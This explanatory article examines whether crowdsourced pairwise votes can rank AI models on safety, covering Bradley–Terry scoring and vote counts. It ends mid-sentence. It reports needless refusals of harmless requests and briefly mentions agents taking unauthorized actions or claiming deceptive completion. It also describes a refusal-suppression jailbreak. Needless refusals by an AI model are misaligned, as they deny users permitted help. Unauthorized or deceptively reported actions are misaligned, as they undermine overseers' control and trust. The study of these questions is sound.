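# Can crowdsourced pairwise votes reliably rank AI models on safety?

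## How paired votes become a ranking, and what a safety ranking must show

A crowdsourced AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on votes by a website's visitors. A visitor sees two answers to the same question, without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. A statistical procedure then turns these choices into one score per model. The best-known site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and took its current name, Arena, on 28 January 2026 (Arena, 2026). By 22 November 2026, it had ranked 427 models for text conversation from 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole site had gathered more than 82 million votes by June.

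Arena asks voters a loose question, which of two replies they like better. Ranking models on safety is a stricter use of the same method, and it could fail in several ways. The votes might measure something other than safety. They might measure safety but not fit any single ranking. Or they might fit one, but sampling error or deliberate rigging could distort it.

### One battle

A visitor to Arena types their own prompt, and two models answer it side by side with their names hidden. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that set out the method, explains that the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because thousands of strangers will not share a grading scale, but each can pick the better of two answers. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone undecided can keep chatting with the same two models until they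 prefer one.

The site reveals both models' names once the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, and visitors may cast as many as they like. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the next prompt goes to a newly drawn pair. To keep the models anonymous, Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that named a model or its maker.

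Since 12 May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which Arena turns into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases, which have nothing to do with the quality of an answer.

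### From votes to scores

Arena first used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game and gives recent games the most weight. This suits players who improve with practice, but a released model mostly stays the same, so the order of the votes should not matter. In the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave "significantly more stable ratings". The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the idea behind the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

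The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor i one number, its score sᵢ, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote against the other. A model that scores 1 higher than its opponent has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances.

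Nobody observes the scores directly. The procedure looks for the scores under which the votes that came in would have been most probable. Write wᵢⱼ for the number of battles that i won against j, and pᵢⱼ for the probability from the formula. The quantity to maximise is then the log-likelihood:

ℓ(s) = Σ (wᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ log pⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs of models

Upsets lower this sum much more than expected results do, so the search finds the scores that make upsets as few and as mild as possible given the votes. At the maximum, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues also divide each battle's weight by the chance that the site would draw that pair. This keeps frequent pairings from dominating the fit.

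The formula doesn't allow for ties, so Arena at first counted each one as half a win for both sides. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared this rule with two older methods. In the first, from 1967, a judge declares a tie whenever two scores are closer than some threshold. The second, from 1970, gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the scores are equal. On Arena's data, both older methods missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary from model to model cut the error about a hundredfold, so ties depend on more than how close two scores are. The half-win rule is awkward for a safety ranking because it treats two models that both refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent the same as two that both explain it.

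The last step is cosmetic, in the words of Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*: Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, to put them in the range of chess ratings. The chess scale uses powers of 10 instead of powers of e, so for a lead of d rating points

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 400 points wins 91%. To keep the scale steady from month to month, Arena (2025) fixed one old model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114 and measured all the others from there. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself, and no rating marks the point at which a model becomes safe enough.

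Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, and B to model C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Because score differences add, odds multiply, so the predicted odds for A over C are 49 to 9. That means A should win about 84% of battles against C, even if no voter has compared the two. A leads B by 147 rating points, B leads C by the same amount, and A leads C by 294.

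This economy is the attraction of the method. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model describes all of them with 426 free numbers. The price shows when voters do compare A with C and prefer A only 60% of the time. No three scores reproduce 70%, 70% and 60%. With equally many votes on each pair, the best fit gives about 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. The order is right and all three percentages are wrong. (If voters preferred C to A outright, there would be no right order to find.)

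### How many votes a lead needs

A lead of 10 rating points corresponds to winning 51.4% of battles, since 10^(10/400) is 1.059 and 1.059/2.059 is 0.514. To distinguish this from an even split under the usual 95% criterion, the observed share of wins must differ from 50% by at least 1.96 standard errors. The standard error for two evenly matched models is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of battles. Setting 1.96 × 0.5/√n equal to 0.0144, the expected margin above 50%, gives n ≈ 4,600 head-to-head votes. With that many votes, a true 10-point lead would meet the criterion only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many.

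The leads at the top of the table are this size. In Arena's text ranking of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the next model. Separating the two by direct votes alone would take about 9,500 votes. Arena needs fewer because battles of either model against third parties also inform the comparison, but this is true only to the extent that the formula holds.

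Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and, since November 2025, a "rank spread", the best and worst places that the intervals allow. In the sample table in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the rankings, the leading model scored 1,124 (interval 1,118 to 1,131) and the second scored 1,098 (1,082 to 1,114). These intervals did not overlap, so the leader could only place first. The second model's interval overlapped with those of four models below it, so it could place anywhere from second to sixth among the ten in the table.

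The spread widens fast with fewer votes. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed, which leaves a margin of about 20 points either way. Rankings for special topics draw on fewer votes. In one such category in December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked a Baidu model first on 179 votes, with a margin of 47 points and a rank spread from 1 to 38.

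A safety category drawn from Arena's everyday traffic would probably have looked much the same. Chiang and colleagues ran the site's conversations through an automatic filter, which flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe. The site then held 240,000 votes, and 3% of that is about 7,200. If those votes were spread evenly over about 50 models, with two models per battle, each model would have fewer than 300 battles.

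### What the formula takes for granted

One model's lead over another can depend on the topic of conversation, which a single score for each model doesn't show. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo, standing in for human voters, judge between GPT-4 and the open model Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. An overall score is an average over whatever visitors happened to ask, so a different mix of prompts would have produced a different lead.

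The formula also treats voters as interchangeable, because it has a term for each model but none for the person voting. If 60% of visitors like a frank answer about drug doses and 40% find it reckless, the fitted scores would show a modest preference for frankness, which describes neither group. The result would flip if cautious voters were the majority. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, survey versions that give each hidden group of voters its own set of scores, and call them "notoriously difficult to analyze".

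Votes must also be independent. A thousand votes from fifty people hold less information than a thousand votes from a thousand people, so when a few enthusiasts vote hundreds of times, a confidence interval that treats every vote as independent is too narrow. This problem was probably mild in Arena's early data, where about 90,000 people cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

Finally, the votes must be sincere. The arithmetic treats a vote from someone who wants a particular company to win exactly like any other.

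Adding terms to the formula can correct for some departures from these assumptions. LMSYS (2024) suspected that long, neatly formatted answers were winning votes because of their appearance, so it added four terms: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Fitting the formula then estimates how much each feature influences votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. Arena corrects for the preference for the left-hand answer in the same way. This method works for distortions that someone has identified and can measure. But if voters mark down a refusal because it annoyed them, a term for refusals would remove the effect of their annoyance together with that of any sound judgment that the refusal was wrong.

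The published margins of error don't indicate whether the scores measure safety. Chiang and colleagues chose a type of interval that stays valid even when the Bradley–Terry formula is false, but in that case it is an interval for the best-fitting score. A narrow interval means that more votes from the same crowd on the same sort of prompts would give nearly the same score.

### The case for voting

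The obvious alternative is a fixed test with an answer key, but once the questions are public they get into training data, and a model can score well because it has already seen them. Voters supply new questions. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that roughly 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt of earlier days. New prompts matter even more for safety, because a developer could train a model to refuse a known list of dangerous requests, and the model could still answer the same requests when they are reworded.

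Crowdsourcing also helps with scale, since no panel of experts will label nine million comparisons. Many questions on the edge of safety have no established right answer, such as how blunt to be with someone who asks about the risks of a drug, or when a warning becomes a lecture. Public opinion seems a reasonable authority on questions of manner like these, at least in part. Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy.

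Developers neither write the prompts nor judge the answers, which is an advantage over the scores that companies report for their own models. But Arena's independence is limited, because it tests unreleased models privately for their makers, shares conversation data with them, and sells evaluations to AI companies. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put Arena's annualised revenue at 100 million dollars.

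The best early evidence that crowd voters judge answers well came from Chiang and colleagues in 2024. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 13B and another 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each comparison. The crowd agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, slightly less often than the two experts agreed with each other (79% for one pairing and 90% for the other).

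The errors were also fairly harmless. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama 2 13B in 81% of battles by the crowd's votes and in 87% and 89% by the experts'. Careless voting shrank the lead without reversing it, as random error does, and more votes can make up for that. But these battles matched a strong model against much weaker ones, and the experts judged general quality. The paper acknowledges that it concentrates on helpfulness and "overlooks" safety, and that "a parallel mechanism" is needed to evaluate safety. In their conference slides for *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Satisfaction cannot be the ultimate metric for a safety ranking, because a person who asks for help with a fraud and gets it may be satisfied.

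### What a safety ranking must show

"Safety" covers several kinds of behaviour, some easier for voters to see than others. Two of these are refusing to help with something dangerous and not refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Voters can see both in a battle, but judging the first may take expertise, because a layperson cannot easily tell a working recipe for a poison from a useless one.

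Honesty is harder to judge from an answer's text. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors, and such voters would reward a fluent falsehood. The remaining behaviour, not acting beyond instructions, concerns models that work as agents, sending emails or changing files on a user's behalf. The text of an agent's answer may not show what it did wrong. The Alignment Index that Arena launched in October 2026 used records of real agent sessions to count failures, including unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion.

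A ranking of models by any of these must pass four tests. The first is validity, which means that the ranking measures safety rather than likeability. The natural check is to compare it with a measurement that does not depend on votes, such as the harmful-compliance rate, the share of test runs in which a model helps with a request it should have refused. If the models that voters rank highest also comply with such requests most often, the ranking has failed, regardless of how many votes it is based on.

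The second test is reliability. The order should stay nearly the same with other voters, other prompts, another sample or another defensible ranking method. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers compared four ranking methods from AI leaderboards, sport and gaming, and found that the choice of method could change the result on the same set of votes.

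The votes must also fit a single order. One check is to compare, for each pair of models, the win rate predicted by the scores with the actual win rate, as in the example of A, B and C. Another is to rank the models separately on dangerous and harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would come first on dangerous requests and last on harmless ones, and any combined ranking would then depend on the weight given to each.

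The fourth test is resistance to manipulation, meaning how many false votes it takes to change a model's rank and how likely the site is to notice them. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested a check that compares each visitor's votes with the historical pattern for the same pairs of models. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of 25 visitors they had hand-picked as abnormal and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 ordinary ones. The abnormal visitors had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, without trying to hide it.

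## The Safety Arena: public votes on answers to dangerous prompts

The Safety Arena (TSArena) is a public website where visitors compare AI models on safety. The site gives two models the same adversarial prompt, written to draw out a harmful answer, and shows their replies side by side without naming the models. Visitors vote for the model that "handled the situation better", and then see the models' names. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI and other developers. The prompts fall into 12 categories. Five cover particular harms: self-harm, hate speech, financial fraud, breaches of privacy and dangers to children. Two cover false information, one medical and one general. The other five test whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (tricks that get round its rules), notices manipulation, shows balanced judgment and manages what the site calls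 "professional refusal".

TSArena's makers complained that the companies that build the leading models also do most of the safety testing, and that Arena measures what users like. Every battle on TSArena concerns safety, whereas unsafe requests were rare in Arena's early traffic. But the makers appear to design the prompts themselves, so the site lacks the steady supply of new questions that makes Arena hard to train for.

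### What 500 battles can show

TSArena's makers wrote that the platform "has" 500 battles across its categories, but it is unclear how many votes that represents. If they use "battle" as Arena does, where each battle ends in one vote, TSArena had 500 votes. They could equally mean 500 prepared prompts, each with two answers, on which any number of people might vote. Their announcement included no separate count of votes, no ranking and no formula for computing one.

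Suppose the 500 refers to votes, spread evenly over 20 models. Each vote involves two models, so each model appears in 1,000/20 = 50 battles. The 95% margin on a win rate near one half is 1.96 × 0.5/√50, or about 14 percentage points. That is about 100 rating points either way, roughly 4.5 times the margin for a model with the 1,000 votes that Arena requires. Such a table could separate a model that wins 70% of its battles from one that wins 40%, but not from one that wins 55%.

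Splitting the votes evenly among 12 categories leaves about 42 per category, or four battles per model.

| Votes on the whole site | What the win rate covers | Battles per model | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All categories together | 50 | ±14 |
| 500 | One category | about 4 | ±48 |
| 6,000 | One category | 50 | ±14 |
| 46,000 | One category | about 384 | ±5 |

A margin of 48 points covers almost every possible win rate. A model as good as its opponents would win all four of its battles one time in 16. If 20 equal models each had four battles in each of 12 categories, luck alone would produce about 15 perfect records.

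If 500 instead means prepared pairs of answers, more votes would show which answer visitors prefer in each pair, but not how the models behave on other prompts, because each model still has only 50 answers to vote on, about four per category. Where voters mostly agree on each pair, the margin of error stays near 14 points however many people vote, and only new prompts would narrow it. The arena's makers acknowledge that their samples for each pair of models are still growing.

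### The question on the ballot

The site counts every vote as a judgment about safety, but which model "handled the situation better" also depends on how helpful each answer was and on its tone. For example, someone claiming to be a nurse might ask for the largest safe dose of a sedative. One model refuses in a single line. The other also withholds the figure, but asks whether someone is in danger and gives the number of a poison helpline. A visitor who considers only whether the answers gave away harmful information would see a tie. Another, who thinks of the person asking, would vote for the second model, and a third, who dislikes being lectured, would vote for the first.

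Asking about each quality separately increases agreement somewhat. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which presents a method for training models on human feedback, compared this design with a single overall question, using paid crowdworkers. Raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness alone, and 66.53% on safety alone. The single question therefore caused some of the disagreement, but raters still disagreed in about a third of cases when asked only about safety.

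Some of that disagreement comes from differing interpretations of "harmful". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited a dataset used to train models to be helpful and harmless. In a check on 400 items, two rounds of labelling produced almost the same totals, with 184 and 183 answers marked unhelpful and 162 and 170 marked harmful. But the labels on individual answers matched only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one annotator labelled "I'm sorry, I still don't understand the question" harmful, while the other labelled it unhelpful. The similar totals are somewhat reassuring for a site that pools votes, provided the disagreements do not favour one model.

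The wording of a dangerous request also affects how harmful people judge it to be. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technical version of the same request.

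Such errors may not cancel out. Less consistent raters also judged the prompts less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a site could not easily screen for it. The wording test covered only seven pairs of prompts, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than stating an abstract preference. Another advantage of TSArena is that both models answer the same prompt. But a voter who misses the danger in a technical request has little reason to prefer the model that declined it.

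TSArena's makers worry that voters may reward a confident-sounding refusal over a thoughtful one. The nearest evidence is mildly reassuring. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 lay people 15 chatbot conversations about common health problems, some phrased confidently and others tentatively. Participants generally found the chatbot confident either way, and its tone had little effect on their trust. But the conversations gave medical advice rather than refusals. Their accuracy and disclaimers also varied along with their tone, so the survey could not isolate the effect of tone.

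Automatic tests can measure the parts of safety separately. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. TSArena uses only adversarial prompts, so it is unlikely to detect a model that also refuses harmless requests. Its results also depend on how voters treat refusals.

### Dangers a voter may not see

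A voter has to recognise a harmful answer before voting against it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using GPT-3 answers that four physicians had sorted by accuracy. Lay participants, who did not know where the answers came from, called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of answers written by doctors.

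These people judged one answer at a time. If voters in a battle judged each answer independently by the same standards, they would give an accurate and an inaccurate answer the same verdict 83% of the time (0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.13). Their votes in those battles would depend on something other than perceived validity.

Results were better in the later survey by Denecke and Gabarron. Depending on the conversation, between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, while between 11% and 36% said the same of the inaccurate advice. The worst case was an inaccurate answer about a headache with disturbed vision, which 36% accepted and 42% rejected, so a vote would still have narrowly rejected it. Denecke and Gabarron set the accuracy labels themselves, without a clinician's check, so the wrong answers may have been easier to spot than a real model's mistakes.

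Omissions are probably harder to catch, since nothing in the answer is false. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians looked for answers that could harm a patient who acted on them. In one example, an alcoholic asked how to quit, and the reply didn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. In another, advice on a child's fever left out that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* found the same problem in answers about shingles. Every chatbot had a median accuracy score of 4.00, yet 66 of 230 answers were potentially unsafe, mainly because they lacked a warning or advice to seek urgent care.

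Even voters who spotted every such failure would need many battles to rank the models. In the physicians' study, 5% of Claude's answers and 13% of GPT-4o's were unsafe, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*. A voter who always rejected the unsafe answer when there was exactly one, and otherwise chose at random, would prefer Claude to GPT-4o in only 54% of battles, because most battles would pair two safe answers. Distinguishing 54% from an even split takes about 600 battles between those two models alone, which is more than TSArena's total if its 500 battles are votes.

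Replies to people in distress are also hard to judge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of the conversations, at least one crowdworker thought such a reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. A single disagreement was enough to count, so a majority may well have agreed with the experts. Still, visitors who vote in TSArena's self-harm category have to make this kind of judgment.

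Other evidence supports voting. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers about medicines, with one answer in each pair by a physician and the other by ChatGPT. They found factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of ChatGPT's answers respectively, so they disagreed about what was wrong, yet they preferred the physician's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the pairs. People can evidently pick the better answer without agreeing on what is wrong with the other, at least when the gap in quality is this wide, but two leading models will usually be much closer.

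The choice can also depend on education. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India two chatbots, one of which, Verity, declined to prescribe medicine. Participants with more education chose Verity 64% of the time, compared with 28% for those with less education. Some participants said a consultation without a prescription had little value.

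### Whether experts would vote better

TSArena's makers say they are developing expert review panels and weighted scoring. Expertise would help most with technical harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, requires developers to state their graders' qualifications, because people without enough expertise may be unsuited to scoring technical answers. A public site that does not ask who its visitors are cannot meet that requirement.

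Experts can also agree in this field. For *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 responses for harm and 50 longer exchanges for how well the model defended itself. Their intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, were 0.853 for harm and 0.912 for defense.

Three psychiatrists agreed far less when Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked them to rate 360 AI answers on mental health using a shared scoring guide. Their agreement on the same measure ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Jafari and colleagues interviewed them and traced this to different clinical philosophies: one put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and a third stressed cultural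 context. Adding raters would make the average score more stable but wouldn't resolve this conflict. An expert panel could therefore greatly improve TSArena's medical misinformation category but still leave its self-harm category in dispute.

Experts' preferences can also differ from their safety ratings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined 5,168 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two answers and also scored each one. The preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one in 46% of cases, which the paper treats as a serious failure of pairwise votes.

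The preferred answer scored higher on harmlessness in 54% of comparisons, tied in 42%, and scored lower in 4%. When the scores differed, clinicians therefore preferred the safer answer about 93% of the time, although the same person gave both judgments, so a general liking for one answer may have raised its safety score. The ties are the larger problem because a vote between two equally safe answers still changes the ranking for reasons unrelated to safety.

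This makes TSArena's results more believable in some categories than in others. A large lead in hate speech or privacy would be fair evidence about the models' behaviour, because a visitor can usually see the insult or the leaked address. A lead in medical misinformation would mainly show which advice looked sound to visitors. Neither lead would show that a model is safe, since an answer can win a battle even when both answers are dangerous.

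### Libra-Leaderboard: two questions beside automatic tests

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a ranking of 26 models that includes a second site called Safety Arena. Visitors vote on which model is more helpful and, separately, which is safer, and can choose a tie on each. They write their own prompts and can apply any of 12 built-in attacks. One of these, refusal suppression, forbids the model to apologise or use words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately", which makes a refusal awkward to phrase. Tutorials explain the attacks and the risks to newcomers.

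Both questions have an "AI Analysis" button. The analysis could alert a layperson to a missing warning about alcohol withdrawal. But if a visitor follows it, the vote reflects a model's assessment and is no longer an independent check on automatic tests.

Li and colleagues describe the votes as part of the models' scores, but they add in a footnote that the arena had only just launched and the ranking did not yet include them. The first release therefore had no vote-based ranking to check. The safety scores came from 57 datasets of dangerous requests, disguised attacks, conflicting instructions and harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse. Average scores ran from 0.55 to 0.90, and the top four models scored between 0.87 and 0.90. Claude 3.5 Haiku came first overall but scored only 0.25 on a test of whether it could keep its hidden instructions secret.

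The site also measures capability, and combines the two scores by their distance from a perfect result on both. With safety x and capability y, each between 0 and 1, the overall score is

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

A model that refuses everything might score 1 on safety and 0 on capability. Its simple average would be 0.50, but this formula gives it 0.29. A model that scores 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on capability has the same average, but the formula gives it 0.49. Readers can see this trade-off and choose another if they dislike it, whereas each TSArena voter makes the trade-off privately.

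The automatic scores are not neutral, since many of the tests rely on AI judges such as GPT-4 and Claude. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that such judges differ over what a safe response is. In one category, Claude Haiku marked most answers unsafe on the ground that a model should give no advice in regulated fields. In *FUSE*, the AI judge ranked responses in roughly the same order as the experts did, but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on average.

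Libra-Leaderboard's safety votes could help expose such errors because visitors supply new prompts and their votes measure something different, namely which answers look safer to the public. A model that ranked high with voters but low on the automatic tests would be a good candidate for expert review. This comparison would only work if visitors voted before opening the AI analysis.

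## How Arena voters treat a model that refuses

Arena voters in effect judge safety whenever one model declines a request and the other complies. Because Arena doesn't ask them about safety, these battles show how voters treat a cautious answer unprompted.

### Refusals in nearly 50,000 battles

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) started with 57,477 of the votes that LMSYS had been collecting since April 2023 and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor sent one prompt and voted on the first pair of answers. This excluded longer chats, in which the visitor might have spent several turns trying to talk a model out of a refusal.

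Pasch then sorted the answers by what the model did and why. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because of harm, law or propriety. In a technical refusal, it declines because of a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. A model can also add a disclaimer and attempt the task anyway. In one example, the model said it did not encourage gambling, then supplied the betting formulas the user had requested.

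Pasch labelled 3,500 of the almost 100,000 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, to label the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the examples held back from training. Its mistakes probably make refusals look more popular than they were, because ordinary answers misclassified as refusals would have raised the refusals' win rate.

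| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles overall, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Technical refusals won about twice as often overall. Models that voiced an ethical concern but still helped did much better, winning 38% overall, though that figure is inflated because some of those battles were against refusals.

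The ties are harder to interpret because Pasch's figures don't separate "tie" from "both are bad". Many of the 41% presumably come from battles in which both models refused, but some may come from voters who disliked both answers.

### What the regression holds constant

Raw win rates can misstate the effect of a refusal because refusals are usually short, voters like long answers, and the models that refuse most may be better or worse than others in ways unrelated to refusing. Pasch therefore used a linear regression to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance of winning, holding constant which models were competing, how long each answer was, how closely its meaning matched the prompt, and whether the opponent had refused or added a disclaimer.

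Voters still penalized refusals. An ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised its chance of losing by 32. A technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 points and raised the chance of losing by 16.

If a tie counts as half a win, an ethical refusal lowers a model's score by about a third of a win. If today's voters react as those voters did, a model that declined three more prompts in every hundred than an otherwise equal rival would fall about 7 rating points behind it. That gap is as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead at the top of Arena's text ranking.

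Refusals seem to matter less outside battles. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two collections of chat logs and found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one and under 1% in the other. Refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback, and users mostly complained about poor answers. This may be because a person chatting with a single model can't see another model do what the first one refused to do, as a voter in a battle can.

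Pasch's controls cannot correct for the fact that the voter normally wrote the prompt and wanted an answer. That voter has a reason to mark down a refusal even when it was justified. The regression has no variable for whether the refusal was justified, and votes alone do not reveal why people cast them. Pasch also warns that Arena's visitors choose to take part and may not represent users in general.

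### Refusals that deserved to lose

Voters may have had good reason to punish many of these refusals. Pasch ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity, on the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal, and it left 70% of them unflagged. The unflagged prompts often involved light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. Voting against a model that won't help with a video game is correct even on safety grounds, because a safety ranking should count needless refusals as failures.

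Needless refusals don't explain the whole penalty, because it was smaller on flagged prompts but did not disappear. Refusals won 11% and lost 43% of battles on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on the others. Excluding ties, they won about one in five battles on flagged prompts and one in nine on the others.

Pasch also breaks the flagged prompts down by category and reports that refusals win 15% of the time on illegal requests and 5% on violent ones. But the win, loss and tie rates for violent prompts are identical to those for sexual prompts, and the two categories of illegal activity also have identical rates. This looks like a copying error, so the breakdown deserves little weight.

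Even on a dangerous prompt, a refusal could lose fairly if the other model found a safe way to help. Pasch's figures don't show what kinds of answers beat the refusals. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared both answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring differences between paired answers without listing in advance what to look for. They had an AI model describe each difference in words, then estimated how each one affected the vote, controlling for length.

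In Arena votes, excluding questions with objectively correct answers such as maths and coding, refusing had the largest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 percentage points. In the battles where this feature was strongest, the losing model had correctly refused a toxic request, but voters overwhelmingly preferred the less safe answer, which often contained unsafe content. Avoiding sexual description also lowered the win rate, by 14 points, and this effect remained after Movva and colleagues removed every battle with an explicit refusal. Irritation at refusals therefore can't be the whole explanation, because some voters wanted the sexual content itself.

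Movva and colleagues also came close to testing whether Arena's votes measure safety. They trained a small model only on Arena's votes, to predict them, then had it choose the best of several answers in a separate test, RewardBench 2. On the safety questions it chose correctly 8.9% of the time, while guessing would have scored 25%. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety score rose to 46.2%, and it did no worse on the other parts of the test.

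Reversing such votes also changed the ranking of the models. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro. These shifts are probably closer to an upper limit on how much caution lowers a model's rating than to an estimate of it. Turning a loss into a win assumes that the refusing model should have won outright, and the analysis left out maths and coding questions, which models presumably seldom refuse.

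Weaker models may benefit when stronger ones refuse. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena's data to estimate how much people want to send risky prompts and which models serve them. They fitted a discrete choice model, a standard economic tool that infers from people's choices how much they value each feature of the options. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often than open-source ones, which allowed lower-quality open-source models to compete for the risky prompts.

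Kireyev and Vitorino are concerned that applying the same moderation rules to every model could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. Their market shares are estimates, since visitors to Arena don't choose which two models appear. But the mechanism applies directly to a leaderboard, where a developer with a mediocre model can win votes by answering prompts that better models decline.

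### The same battles with AI judges

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same battles to two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and asked each to pick the better answer or call a tie. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama did, compared with 8% when people voted.

The jump is smaller than it looks, because the AI judges seldom called ties. In battles involving an ordinary answer, people declared a tie 31% of the time, GPT-4o 9% and Llama 3%. With fewer ties, almost every kind of answer wins more often. Counting only the decided battles gives a fairer comparison:

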